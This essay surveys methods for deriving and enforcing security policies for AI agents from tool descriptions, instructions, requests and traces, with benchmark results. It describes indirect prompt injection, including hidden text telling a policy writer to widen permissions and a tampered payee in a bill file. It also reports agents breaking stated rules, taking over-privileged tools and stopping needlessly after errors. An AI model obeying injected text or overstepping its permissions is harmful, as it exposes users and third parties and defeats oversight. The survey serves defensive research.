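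One tool in Shi and colleagues' survey submits orders to a financial exchange. Its description includes the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order immediately. If the developer planned the prompt and never wrote it, the description is better evidence of intent than the code. The specification should then require approval before an order, a rule that no analysis of the code could recover. The developer may instead have expected the user's own agent software to show the prompt. In that case, the description would be true of the whole system, and the checker, which reads only the server's code, would have wrongly reported a mismatch.

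A description that promises more than the code does can also be advertising. Another tool's description is "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database", but the tool runs any command it receives and saves the changes. An analyst who can't tell whether a description is a plan or an advertisement still has reason to trust it more readily when it restricts the tool than when it adds capabilities. Treating an unplanned safeguard as intended leads to some unnecessary approval requests, whereas doing the same with an unplanned feature, such as a search of cloud files, could give the agent access it was never supposed to have.

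When developers change a tool and forget to update its description, the code is the better evidence. One tool in the survey has a description about local weather forecasts, but its function is named `query_exchange_rates`, takes two currency codes and contacts a currency service. Everything except the description points to exchange rates, so the developer probably copied the description from another tool.

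When a description and its code disagree, either one can be wrong, even in mature projects. Kiecker and colleagues built a tool that has a model write tests for a function and then a new version of it, both from the function's documentation. The tool reports a conflict only if the new version passes every test that the existing code passes and at least one that it fails. In a Java library, it found a text-matching function whose documentation wrongly described it as ignoring case, and the developers corrected one word of the documentation. In a C# library, it found a bug in the code of a function that was documented as returning random numbers from any range but crashed near the top of the scale.

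The project's history can help show whether the description or the code is wrong. If the code changed last year and the description is three years old, the description is more likely to be out of date. But the recent change to the code may itself be the mistake.

A third tool in the survey is described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (OCR extracts text from images). Its code uploads the file to an outside service, which the description does not mention. Shi and colleagues read the description as a claim that the conversion happens on the user's computer. But "local" may refer only to where the file is, and a developer who relied on an online service may not have thought there was anything to disclose. The researchers avoid attributing malice to individual developers, since such gaps can come from carelessness.

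If a developer did hide an upload on purpose, the code would show exactly what that developer wanted. The blind copies in `postmark-mcp` were intentional, but they don't belong in a specification for an agent that sends a company's email. The description is a better guide here, even if it is insincere, because it is what the company agreed to when it installed the tool. An analyst can ask what the developer meant when a feature is unfinished or a description is out of date, but deliberate concealment makes the developer's wishes irrelevant, and the analyst then needs to know what the people who deploy the agent would accept.

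Suppose the description of the shop's `issue_refund` tool were "Refund a customer up to $200", but the code still accepted any amount. If a programmer forgot to write the check, or a dishonest employee removed it, the intended limit is $200. If the managers abolished the limit and nobody updated the description, there is no limit. Xu and colleagues argue that a tool cannot determine which side is wrong, so theirs highlights the conflicting passages and leaves the decision to a developer. For the refund limit, the managers would be better people to ask, since the developer might be the employee who removed the check.

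## Policies drafted from an agent's instructions and tool definitions

If the shop's managers put their $200 refund limit in the agent's instructions or in a staff manual, nobody has to infer it from code. Written rules are direct evidence of what someone wants, but a model may still break them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) found that GPT-5 broke rules in its own instructions in at least 20% of simulated airline tasks. A policy engine, a separate program that allows or denies each tool call, can enforce a rule whatever the model does. Someone first has to translate the rule into a formal language, and researchers have begun using language models for this.

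### From an instruction to a Cedar rule

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that takes as input an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), its tool definitions and any policy documents. A program converts the tool definitions into a schema, which lists the actions and arguments that rules may mention. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts rules in Cedar, an open-source permissions language that AWS developed. A false tool description could mislead the model at this stage.

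Two checkers review the draft. One is conventional software that looks for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, rules that can never apply and rules that conflict. It returns any errors to the model, which can retry up to three times. The other, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

In the researchers' medical example, one instruction tells the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's explicit confirmation before changing a record. In simplified form, the resulting rule is:

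```
forbid any call
when { tool writes to a patient record &&
       session.pending_write_confirmed == false };
```

Cedar does not store earlier steps, so it cannot check whether the agent restated anything. A separate program reads the conversation and sets `pending_write_confirmed` to true or false. Cedar guarantees only that a write fails when this value is false, and the value can be wrong. The instruction accepts the patient's name with either a date of birth or a record number, but according to a comment in the published rules, the program checks for both the date of birth and the record number. An agent that restated only the name and date of birth would follow the instruction and still be unable to write.

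### Where the 88 rules came from

Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of simulated tasks such as checking patients' records and ordering medication. The benchmark had no safety policy, so they used one that Hong and colleagues had created for it. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of the policy's rules from a description of the agent's job and its tool definitions. An automated hazard analysis with GPT-5 then produced 5,138 more, and Hong's team reduced a small random sample of these to 38. The team automated the process to keep their own preferences out of it, and no clinician took part. The 88 rules therefore reflect model-generated standards for a medical agent, and even a perfect translation of them would not show what any hospital wants.

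Hong and colleagues first tried to reconstruct policies from the answers that other benchmarks count as correct, but those answers conflicted. In one sales benchmark, the agent is supposed to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a lead is qualified, yet it is supposed to answer a nearly identical question in another task.

Hong and colleagues then judged that 31 of the 88 medical rules did not apply to the agent's conduct. Some only gave information, some concerned the system as a whole, and some were impossible with the agent's tools. They considered 34 of the other 57 enforceable in code. Of those 34, they wrote checks for 23, one was already in the benchmark, and ten required medical knowledge they lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The 23 checks cover about two-thirds of the rules they thought code could enforce, which makes the checks a stronger competitor than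 they appear when counted against all 88 rules.

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their policy covers more of the 88 rules than the hand-written checks do, but don't give a count. Their published policy has 39 prohibitions, 19 citing the policy text and 20 citing the code of Hong and colleagues' tools. The claim may still be true, because one prohibition can cover several of the 88 rules. Their main evidence is that the Cedar policy blocks more runs, but a few very broad rules could also cause this.

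### What the blocked runs show

The researchers tested the Cedar policy by replaying recorded runs, apparently from Hong and colleagues' experiments, rather than by running an agent under it. They counted a run as blocked if the policy would have denied one of its calls. The recordings came from three setups, in which the agent had generic web requests, eight named tools, or the same eight tools with the hand-written checks. The next table combines both teams' results on the 300 ordinary tasks, which contain no attempt to manipulate the agent. The last column subtracts the blocked runs with a write from all blocked runs.

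| Setup | Tasks completed in the original runs | Runs that broke a hand-coded rule | Cedar blocked, runs that tried to write | Cedar blocked, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic requests | 64% | 39% | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Named tools | 59% | 23% | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Named tools with checks | 67% | 0% | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |

The policy blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to write to a record. On another set of tasks, in which the user tried to manipulate the agent, it blocked every such run. A one-line policy that denied all writes would have scored 100% on both sets, so the block rate can't show that the policy distinguishes harmful writes from useful ones.

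The high rate could still reflect thorough enforcement. The two rules that fired most often were the one about restating the patient and one that requires confirmation of every write. Each denied 416 calls, and both depend on `pending_write_confirmed`, so they are nearly the same check counted twice. If the agents changed records without confirming the patient, the policy was right to deny those calls. In live use, an agent could have responded to the denial by asking for confirmation and trying again. A recorded agent can't respond, so a run that needed one more question looks the same as a run that the policy would have caused to fail.

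If the recordings are from Hong and colleagues, the lack of a user to give confirmation does not explain why Cedar blocked 85 of 86 writing runs in the setup with hand-written checks. The benchmark's original tasks were not designed around confirmation. But Hong and colleagues added a second model that played the user and knew the patient's details, and comments in the Cedar rules describe a confirmation step in their tools, in which the user replies "CONFIRM".

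Some of the rules also seem unfit for the setting. The policy text tells the agent to stop after a tool error, report it and propose safe next steps. The Cedar version denies any call that follows an error, and it has no exception for a corrected request. Hong and colleagues' checks work by returning an error that explains the problem, so that the agent can fix its request, and they think this is why the agent completed more tasks with the checks than without them. Under the Cedar policy, the corrected request would itself be a violation. This rule fired 346 times and also applies to reading, so it may account for many of the blocked runs that never tried to write. (Mondl and colleagues state that such runs cannot be blocked, but their own totals imply that many were.)

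The agent completed two-thirds of its tasks in the setup with checks, so a policy that would have interrupted nearly every writing run is probably too strict. Only a live test could show how much work the agent would recover after a denial. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage rather than usefulness, though they warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way.

### Rules that the text did not contain

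The 20 prohibitions that cite tool code came from outside the main pipeline. Claude Opus 4.7 copied them from Hong and colleagues' tools because the policy text lacked them and the comparison would otherwise have been unfair. They cover details such as which coding system a prescription must use and account for about a third of all denials.

Under the policy, the agent should mark an order as urgent only if the user asks for that, but the tool code allows only one priority, "stat", which means urgent. With both rules in force, the agent can never mark an order as routine, so it has to leave the priority of an ordinary order blank. The conventional checker would not report a contradiction, because some orders satisfy both rules. The "stat" rule alone denied 280 calls.

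A rule can cite the text and still add something that isn't in it. The instruction to retrieve only the information that is needed became a ban on requests for more than 50 entries. According to a comment, legitimate requests in the recordings were usually for 10 or fewer, so the limit was inferred from observed behavior.

### AgentPex: only rules stated outright

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, try to avoid such additions. Their tool, AgentPex, has a model extract only concrete rules that the agent's instructions or tool definitions state outright, and return nothing if there are none. The same model then scores recorded runs against these rules. AgentPex doesn't block anything, so a mistaken rule causes a false alarm rather than a failed task.

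AgentPex was tested on 424 runs in which three older models handled simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. It extracted 68 rules about responses and 36 about the order of steps from the airline instructions. The benchmark scores only the final state of the database and what the agent tells the customer. AgentPex found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broken at least one procedure in 48 (83%) of 58 runs with a perfect score.

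Most of these violations may not matter much. The most common, with 449 instances for Claude, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibit. In 11 other cases, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. A more serious violation was o4-mini changing accounts without checking the customer's identity, which happened seven times. All of these break explicit rules, and Sharma and colleagues ask how designers should separate commands from advice. A policy engine that enforced every stated rule equally could block a refund because the agent wrote to the customer in the same message as the tool call.

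The evidence on how accurately AgentPex extracts rules is thin. The researchers checked ten rules by hand and found that the instructions fully supported nine, while the tenth had lost a condition. They also checked ten passages from the instructions and found nine of them among the rules. With samples this small, either true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Losing a condition can broaden what a rule allows. For example, "refund damaged goods" without the word "damaged" allows every refund.

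AgentPex also has a model predict the steps a good agent would take for each task, and it lowers the score of agents that depart from them, even though nobody stated those steps. One agent cancelled two duplicate bookings correctly but lost points for not looking them up again afterwards. Checking again may be good practice, but a predicted step is weaker evidence of what the airline wants than a sentence in its instructions.

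### IBM's guards for individual tools

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) attaches rules to the tools they restrict. A model reads the policy document and collects the passages that apply to each tool. The passages for an airline's `cancel_reservation` tool include rules that allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, require insurance for some fares after that, and require the customer's confirmation. The model also writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests.

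A model then turns the examples into tests and writes a guard, a short program that runs just before the tool. It revises the guard until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. Guards can read the conversation and look up data, so this one could check when the customer booked. But if the model misunderstands a passage, its tests and its guard may contain the same mistake, so the researchers also wrote 61 tests by hand.

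GPT-4o, the best model for collecting passages, found 77% of the relevant ones with 88% precision. Its combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers added unrelated policies to the document, like those a long company manual might contain. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from hand-picked passages passed 82% of the handwritten tests on average, compared with 75% for guards based on GPT-4o's selection. The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed than on those they should have refused.

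On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy prohibits, the full system raised the success rate on a single attempt from 45% to 69% and the chance of succeeding in all ten attempts from 23% to 50%. The researchers did not report results for the benchmark's other 28 tasks, which would better show whether the guards refuse legitimate requests.

Hong and colleagues ran all 50 tasks in a corrected version of the airline benchmark, using their own handwritten guards. The success rate rose from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% with GPT-5. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the guards showed no sign of obstructing useful work. No comparable evidence exists yet for the Cedar policy or IBM's generated guards.

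Guards also cannot make an agent act. If a customer is entitled to a cancellation and the agent refuses, the agent calls no tool, so no guard runs. A Cedar policy has the same limitation, but a tool like AgentPex could detect the omission because it reads the whole run.

In IBM's pipeline, an expert can optionally review the collected passages. The review screen shows which parts of the policy document are not attached to any tool, so the expert can look for omissions. The developers who reviewed AgentBound's permission lists had no such help, and none of them reported a missing permission.

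### Amazon's service for writing policies in plain English

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercially available policy engine that checks every tool call passing through Amazon's gateway for agents. Developers can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English, in which case the service drafts the policy, checks it against the tool definitions, and flags policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. AWS now uses Dogwood, a language that is compatible with Cedar and can also refer to earlier steps in a session.

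AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank that allows refunds only from 9:00 to 17:00 UTC and only up to $2,500. In simplified form, the service produces:

```
permit issue_refund
when { 9:00 <= time <= 17:00 }
when { amount <= 2500 };
```

This translation is easy because someone at the bank had already written both limits down.

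The service first splits the document into single rules and sets aside any that it cannot enforce. For example, it cannot enforce an instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest, because the instruction doesn't specify an action to allow or deny. It also cannot enforce a ban on transfers during bank holidays, because Dogwood has no calendar. The service lists these rules separately so the developer can see which ones still need another safeguard. AWS also asks authors to replace vague words such as "recently" with a definite period, and by that standard "retrieve only what's needed" would have needed a number.

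The service still fills some gaps itself. In one example, the bank limits transfers to a total of $50,000 over 12 hours but doesn't specify whether failed transfers count. The generated rule counts every attempt. AWS considers this the safer reading, but the bank may not want it. A customer whose $30,000 transfer failed because of a typing error couldn't retry it within 12 hours, since the two attempts would total $60,000.

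AWS's post gives no error rates for these translations. AWS recommends that a person compare each generated rule with its source sentence, because the automatic checks cannot confirm that the rule matches its author's intent. In the transfer example, the reviewer would have to notice that the rule counts requests rather than completed transfers, and know which the bank wants to count.

AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* also recommends testing generated policies in log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. Reviewers can spot overly strict rules in such a log much more easily than missing ones. A $250 refund that the policy should have denied looks like any other entry unless the reviewer knows about the $200 limit. Mondl and colleagues' replay was in effect a log-only test. It showed the draft policy interrupting 85 of the 86 runs that tried to update a record, a result that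 a hospital would want to understand before enforcing the policy.

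## Permissions inferred from each user's request

Standing instructions can supply an agent's rules if the agent has one job. But a general-purpose assistant may be able to read files, send email and move money, with few instructions beyond being helpful. As with the browser agent asked to comment on a GitLab issue, its intended behavior depends on the user's request, not on how it was built, so some systems infer permissions separately for each request.

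An agent's build can allow much more than a user's request needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub through a common type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools in that repository. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* estimates how much more an analyst can learn from a request than from the agent's role alone. Limiting agents' access by role removed 27.9% of their excess access, weighted by severity, and limiting it by both role and task removed 84.4%.

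### Paying a bill under Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes a policy when a request arrives. The model reads the request and the tool definitions, drops the tools the task does not need, and limits the arguments of the rest. A conventional program then checks every tool call. It applies prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that matches no rule. The agent receives an explanation of each refusal, so it can try something else.

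Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill in `bill-june.txt`. This example is invented, but Progent's rules have the same form. The request names the file but not the payee or the amount, so the model could reasonably write either of two policies:

```
Narrow:  allow read_file  when path == "bill-june.txt"

Broad:   allow read_file  when path == "bill-june.txt"
         allow send_money to any recipient
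```

After each tool call, Progent can revise the policy. A model first decides whether the call could justify a revision, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Here, the bill asks for $84 to be paid to City Power, so the proposal would be:

```
allow read_file  when path == "bill-june.txt"
allow send_money when recipient == "City Power" and amount == 84
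```

Progent then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the old policy P allows, and P′ is the new policy, it applies the revision automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, the revision counts as an expansion and needs approval. Changing the payee from one company to another is therefore an expansion, even though it doesn't make the policy longer.

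If the first policy is the narrow one, permission to pay City Power expands it, and the user can be asked to confirm the payee and the amount. If the first policy is the broad one, the same revision narrows it, so nobody has to confirm anything. In that case, if an attacker had replaced the payee's name in the file, the revision would allow payments only to the attacker, and the solver would accept it because it allows fewer calls than before. The comparison prevents the agent from gaining permissions without confirmation, but it can't correct a first policy that was too broad.

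### Model-written policies against human review

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. Attackers hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). GPT-4o, an older model, ran the agent and wrote the policies. The agent could always use harmless read-only tools.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded |
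|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Written once, from the request | 2.5% |
| Revised during the task, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Revised, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy accounts for most of the improvement, so the request alone was usually enough to rule out what the attackers wanted. Ruling out an attack is easier than describing exactly what the user wanted. A policy for summarizing email can stop a theft by omitting `send_money`, even if several of its other limits are wrong.

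The 0% in the last row depends on the researchers' assumption that the reviewer is unusually careful and would never allow payments to an unrestricted recipient or agree to add a malicious address. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, which would keep interruptions low. That figure may be low partly because the first policies were broad and left less to expand.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, model-written policies reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and human-written rules reduced it to 0%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without already knowing which tools to trust. The people who wrote the rules had an advantage because they could add knowledge that was not in the request or the tool definitions.

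As with the Cedar policy, completed tasks matter as much as blocked attacks. Shi and colleagues report that Progent largely preserved agents' ability to finish tasks. A later test by a rival team, described below, found much larger losses on some tasks.

### What the policy writer may read

If a model infers the user's intent from everything the agent has read, anyone who can send the user an email can influence the result. Shi and colleagues tested attacks on the policy writer, including hidden text instructing it to update the policy to permit the attacker's tools. These attacks succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones, even when every expansion of the policy was approved automatically.

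Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, avoid the problem by restricting what the policy writer can read. Their system, Conseca, gives it the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In their prototype, this context includes the date, the users' names and email addresses, and the names of files and folders. The agent can still read emails and files, but the policy writer cannot, so instructions inside them cannot change the policy.

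In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. In simplified form, Conseca writes:

```
send_email:    allow if the sender is alice,
               the recipient's address contains "@work.com"
               and the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email:  never allow
```

The ban on deleting email follows from the request, but the rule about the subject fits the request poorly. Alice wanted replies to urgent messages, and an urgent message may have the subject "Server down". The policy would block a reply with that subject and allow a trivial one with "urgent" in its subject. Conseca also generates a reason for each rule. Here the reason limits recipients to users on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address containing "@work.com", including one at `work.com.example.net`. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that rules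 and reasons match.

The researchers tested Conseca on 20 of their own tasks, five times each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, and none under one that prohibited all changes. The researchers then planted an email with instructions to forward messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca allowed forwarding in only one task, where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

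That exception may have been what the user wanted, but it also let an outsider's email determine what the agent did. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge a related difficulty with requests such as one to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The user has delegated the decision to the manager, and a policy writer that cannot read the email cannot predict which actions it will require. Progent can read the email and propose broader permissions, but then someone has to determine whether the manager really wrote it.

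*Beyond OAuth* (2026) treats a request as incomplete if it only tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Its system, PAuth, then asks the user for permission. If the agent first replaces the request with a statement of the operations to perform, PAuth can check each call against that statement. The test set has 100 user tasks and 634 unauthorized calls. *PAuth*, a summary of the same project, reports that the system completed every harmless test without extra permissions and raised a warning in every attack. These results are for tasks that spell out what they authorize, and ordinary users' requests often don't.

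Keeping outside text away from the model that writes the policy protects it from manipulation, but the model can still misinterpret the request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Conseca for assuming that this model is itself safe. Conseca can also trust the wrong context. Its prototype trusts file names, but if the agent saves an attachment under its original name, an outsider has chosen that name.

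### ActGov: rules drafted before the request arrives

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts general rules before deployment, using tool specifications, records of harmless tasks and records of successful attacks. Harmless tasks can show that a rule is too strict, and attacks can show that a rule is missing. Under its instructions, the model may use evidence from attacks to restrict permissions but never to grant them, because otherwise an action that an attacker caused could become a precedent for allowing that action.

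ActGov uses each request to determine which tools and resources the task needs, then applies its general rules to each call within those limits. To apply them, it converts each call's circumstances into a fixed list of facts, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an outside document. A model supplies the facts that require reading, and a conventional program makes the decision. For the electricity bill, one rule might require the user's approval if the payee's name came only from a file.

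Before deployment, an SMT solver looks for gaps in the rules. For each safety condition S, it searches for a case in which

Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬S(r, v)

Here r is a possible combination of facts and v is the policy's decision about it. If the solver finds a case that violates the condition, the model has to revise the policy. If there is no such case, the policy meets the condition for every combination of facts. The proof doesn't show that the condition is what users want, or that the model will identify the facts correctly. For example, if the model mistakes a payee from a tampered file for the user's own choice, the policy will apply its rules to false information.

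Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent using four models, three of them newer than those in Progent's tests. They tested both on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table shows averages over the four models. Completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

| Protection | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
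|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 4.9% | 64% | 7.0% |
| ActGov | 70% | 0% | 58% | 0.6% |
| Progent | 59% | 0.4% | 15% | 1.8% |

On AgentDyn, about five fewer attacks per hundred succeeded with Progent than with no protection, but the agents completed 49 fewer ordinary tasks per hundred. On AgentDojo, the loss varied widely by model, from 6 percentage points with DeepSeek-v4-pro to 35 with MiniMax-M2.5. Zhang and colleagues describe Progent as enforcing predefined privileges, so they may not have let it expand its policies as its designers intended. That would hurt it most on AgentDyn, where the agent often discovers what it needs only after starting.

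ActGov also had more help, since GPT-5.5 refined its rules over ten rounds, with human review, using material from the same benchmark they were tested on. The researchers divided the attack cases into training and test sets, but the test seems to have included all 60 of AgentDyn's user tasks, because the completion rates are all multiples of 1/60. Those tasks probably include the ones the rules came from. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules drafted from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 10% of tasks, compared with 60% under rules drafted from AgentDyn itself. When they applied AgentDyn's rules to AgentDojo, its completion rate fell from 76% to 22%. No attacks succeeded in either case, because the transferred rules blocked so much.

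The choice of policy writer also affected how many tasks the agent completed. In a smaller test without human review, three models drafted rules from the same material. All three sets of rules kept successful attacks below 1%, but the agent completed 53% of tasks under DeepSeek-v4-pro's rules and only about 30% under the other two, a difference that the attack rates alone would not have shown.

### How well models judge necessary privilege

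All three systems rely on a model's judgment of what a task requires. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests that judgment on 120 realistic terminal tasks. For each task, models had to list the files that an agent should be able to read, write or run. People had reviewed the correct permissions, and automatic tests checked whether the task still worked and whether attacks succeeded.

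The models often omitted permissions that the task needed while granting others that it didn't, sometimes to sensitive files. Making them stricter or more lenient overall would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other. With more reasoning, each model erred more consistently in its own direction, granting either too much access or too little.

Splitting the job into two steps worked better. A model first simulated the task to find every permission it might need, then reviewed each one and removed those it couldn't justify. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

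*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) instead studied which tool an agent chooses when it already has permission to use several. This is the test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents often chose more powerful tools than they needed. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three powerful ones, and two models and human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent had up to five turns.

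Agents used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones in anywhere from under 3% of scenarios (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 65% (Qwen3-8B). Errors made this more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. Many agents wrongly treated a temporary error as evidence that the task needed more privilege.

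Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably correct their unnecessary use of powerful tools. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's unnecessary use of these tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For another model, unnecessary use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to choose narrow tools worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%.

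Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry tools at the same level after an error. The first call to each narrow tool failed, but a second call would succeed. The results for Qwen3.5-397B were:

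| Information given to the agent | Used a powerful tool before trying every narrow one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the agent usually tried all the narrow tools once and then used a powerful one anyway. The measure in the first column, which Yang and colleagues also used, does not count these cases, so it can make an agent look much more careful than it is. Without labels or the instruction, Kimi K2.5 scored 18% on that measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87% of scenarios.

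Irrelevant labels giving the tools' response times did not reduce the use of powerful tools on any model. In a smaller test on two models, the privilege labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their values were random. These results suggest that a rough indication of privilege is useful. However, on five of the eight models, the agent finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without a powerful tool, even in the best condition.

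Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake. It rarely used a powerful tool, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 20% of scenarios. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, although a second attempt would have succeeded. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32%.

Neither study of tool choice covers the newest models. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a separate test of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that also found substantial over-privilege.

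### Who pays for each error

If permissions are too broad, the user may not notice for months, because the task still succeeds and the extra permissions matter only when an attacker exploits them or they are used by mistake. The harm may then fall on people who had no part in the request, such as customers whose records are in a database or friends whose messages are in the user's inbox. Finer permissions would prevent some of this. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the remaining excess permissions, weighted by severity, because one permission covered both harmless and sensitive data.

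Permissions that are too narrow hurt the user immediately, because the task fails or the agent wastes time looking for another route. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in environments with restricted access to networks, files and system privileges, without telling them about the restrictions. Blocked agents tended to run out of time or produce wrong solutions instead of stopping early, so a user might not learn that a permission was missing.

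Users complain about blocked tasks but rarely about excess permissions, so a company that adjusts its policies in response to complaints will tend to broaden them. Asking users to approve each expansion is also a weak check. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, one vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably legitimate, but a user who approves nearly everything may not be reading closely. When several minimal sets of permissions would do, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the approver, which would at least give them something to compare.

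A request is also good evidence of intent only if the person making it is entitled to decide. Progent assumes that the user is benign, which is reasonable for someone's own assistant. The shop's refund agent takes requests from customers, and a customer who asks for $250 back doesn't change what the managers want. Progent handles this with fixed rules that take priority over the ones it infers. For a customer who wants a refund on order 5512, the combined policy might be:

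```
Fixed:     forbid issue_refund when amount > 200
Inferred:  allow  issue_refund when order == 5512
```

A model can write the second rule from the customer's message. The first has to come from the shop.

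## Specifications learned from records of agents at work

An agent's owners may have months of traces even if nobody has written down its rules. Researchers can learn rules from these traces, as Ammons and colleagues learned the correct use of sockets by watching programs run. Such rules can be more detailed than a list of permissions, because a trace shows each call's arguments, its time and the calls before it. But the rules describe what the agent did, so they match its owners' wishes only where the agent already behaved well.

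### AgentGuardian: rules from a trial period

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents software that learns a policy during a staging phase, a trial period in which users give the agent only legitimate tasks. The software first builds a graph of tool calls, with an arrow from one tool to another if the agent called the second directly after the first in at least one staging run. One research agent always listed the files in a folder, read some of them and then searched the web, so the policy would stop it from starting with a web search.

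AgentGuardian also learns which inputs each tool may receive. Listing every acceptable value would be impractical, so it looks for groups of similar calls. It converts each call into 150 numbers. Six of these describe attributes such as the time of day and the length of the input, and the rest encode the tool, its input, the model's reasoning and the result. For a travel agent, calls about New York, Washington and Chicago might form one group. AgentGuardian then writes a rule for each group, with text patterns that cover the inputs and ranges that cover the numeric attributes. A call has to satisfy both parts of the policy:

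allow(call) = (the graph contains the path to this tool) and (the call matches at least one group's rule)

If a call fails, AgentGuardian raises an alert and tells the agent's model, and in serious cases it can stop the agent. One published rule covers the research agent's file reader. In simplified form, with `*` for any text without spaces:

```
hours: 07:33 to 20:25
path:  ./Cars/*.txt  or  ./AI/ai-*-2025.txt  or  ./*.txt
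```

Abaev and colleagues describe this rule as limiting the agent to certain files in two folders. But as printed, the third pattern accepts any text file whose path begins with `./` and has no spaces, so the other two patterns have no effect. The hours may instead be too narrow, because they are the times of the earliest and latest calls in the traces, though the paper describes them as normal working hours. Traces can reveal a real rule about office hours that an analyst would miss by reading only the code, but they can also lead the analyst to infer a rule that nobody made.

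Traces have the advantage of showing how a particular agent uses a general tool. A research assistant may use a file reader for office documents, and an IT support agent may use the same tool for system settings. AgentGuardian generates separate rules for each agent, whereas a permission such as `filesystem.read` would be identical for both.

### False denials after sixty runs

The researchers tested AgentGuardian on a research assistant that emails summaries and on an IT support application, with GPT-4.1 running the agents. For each application, they wrote 100 legitimate requests, using 60 for staging and 40 for the test, and added 10 requests that the policy should block.

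| Result | Research assistant | IT support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Legitimate requests wrongly denied | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
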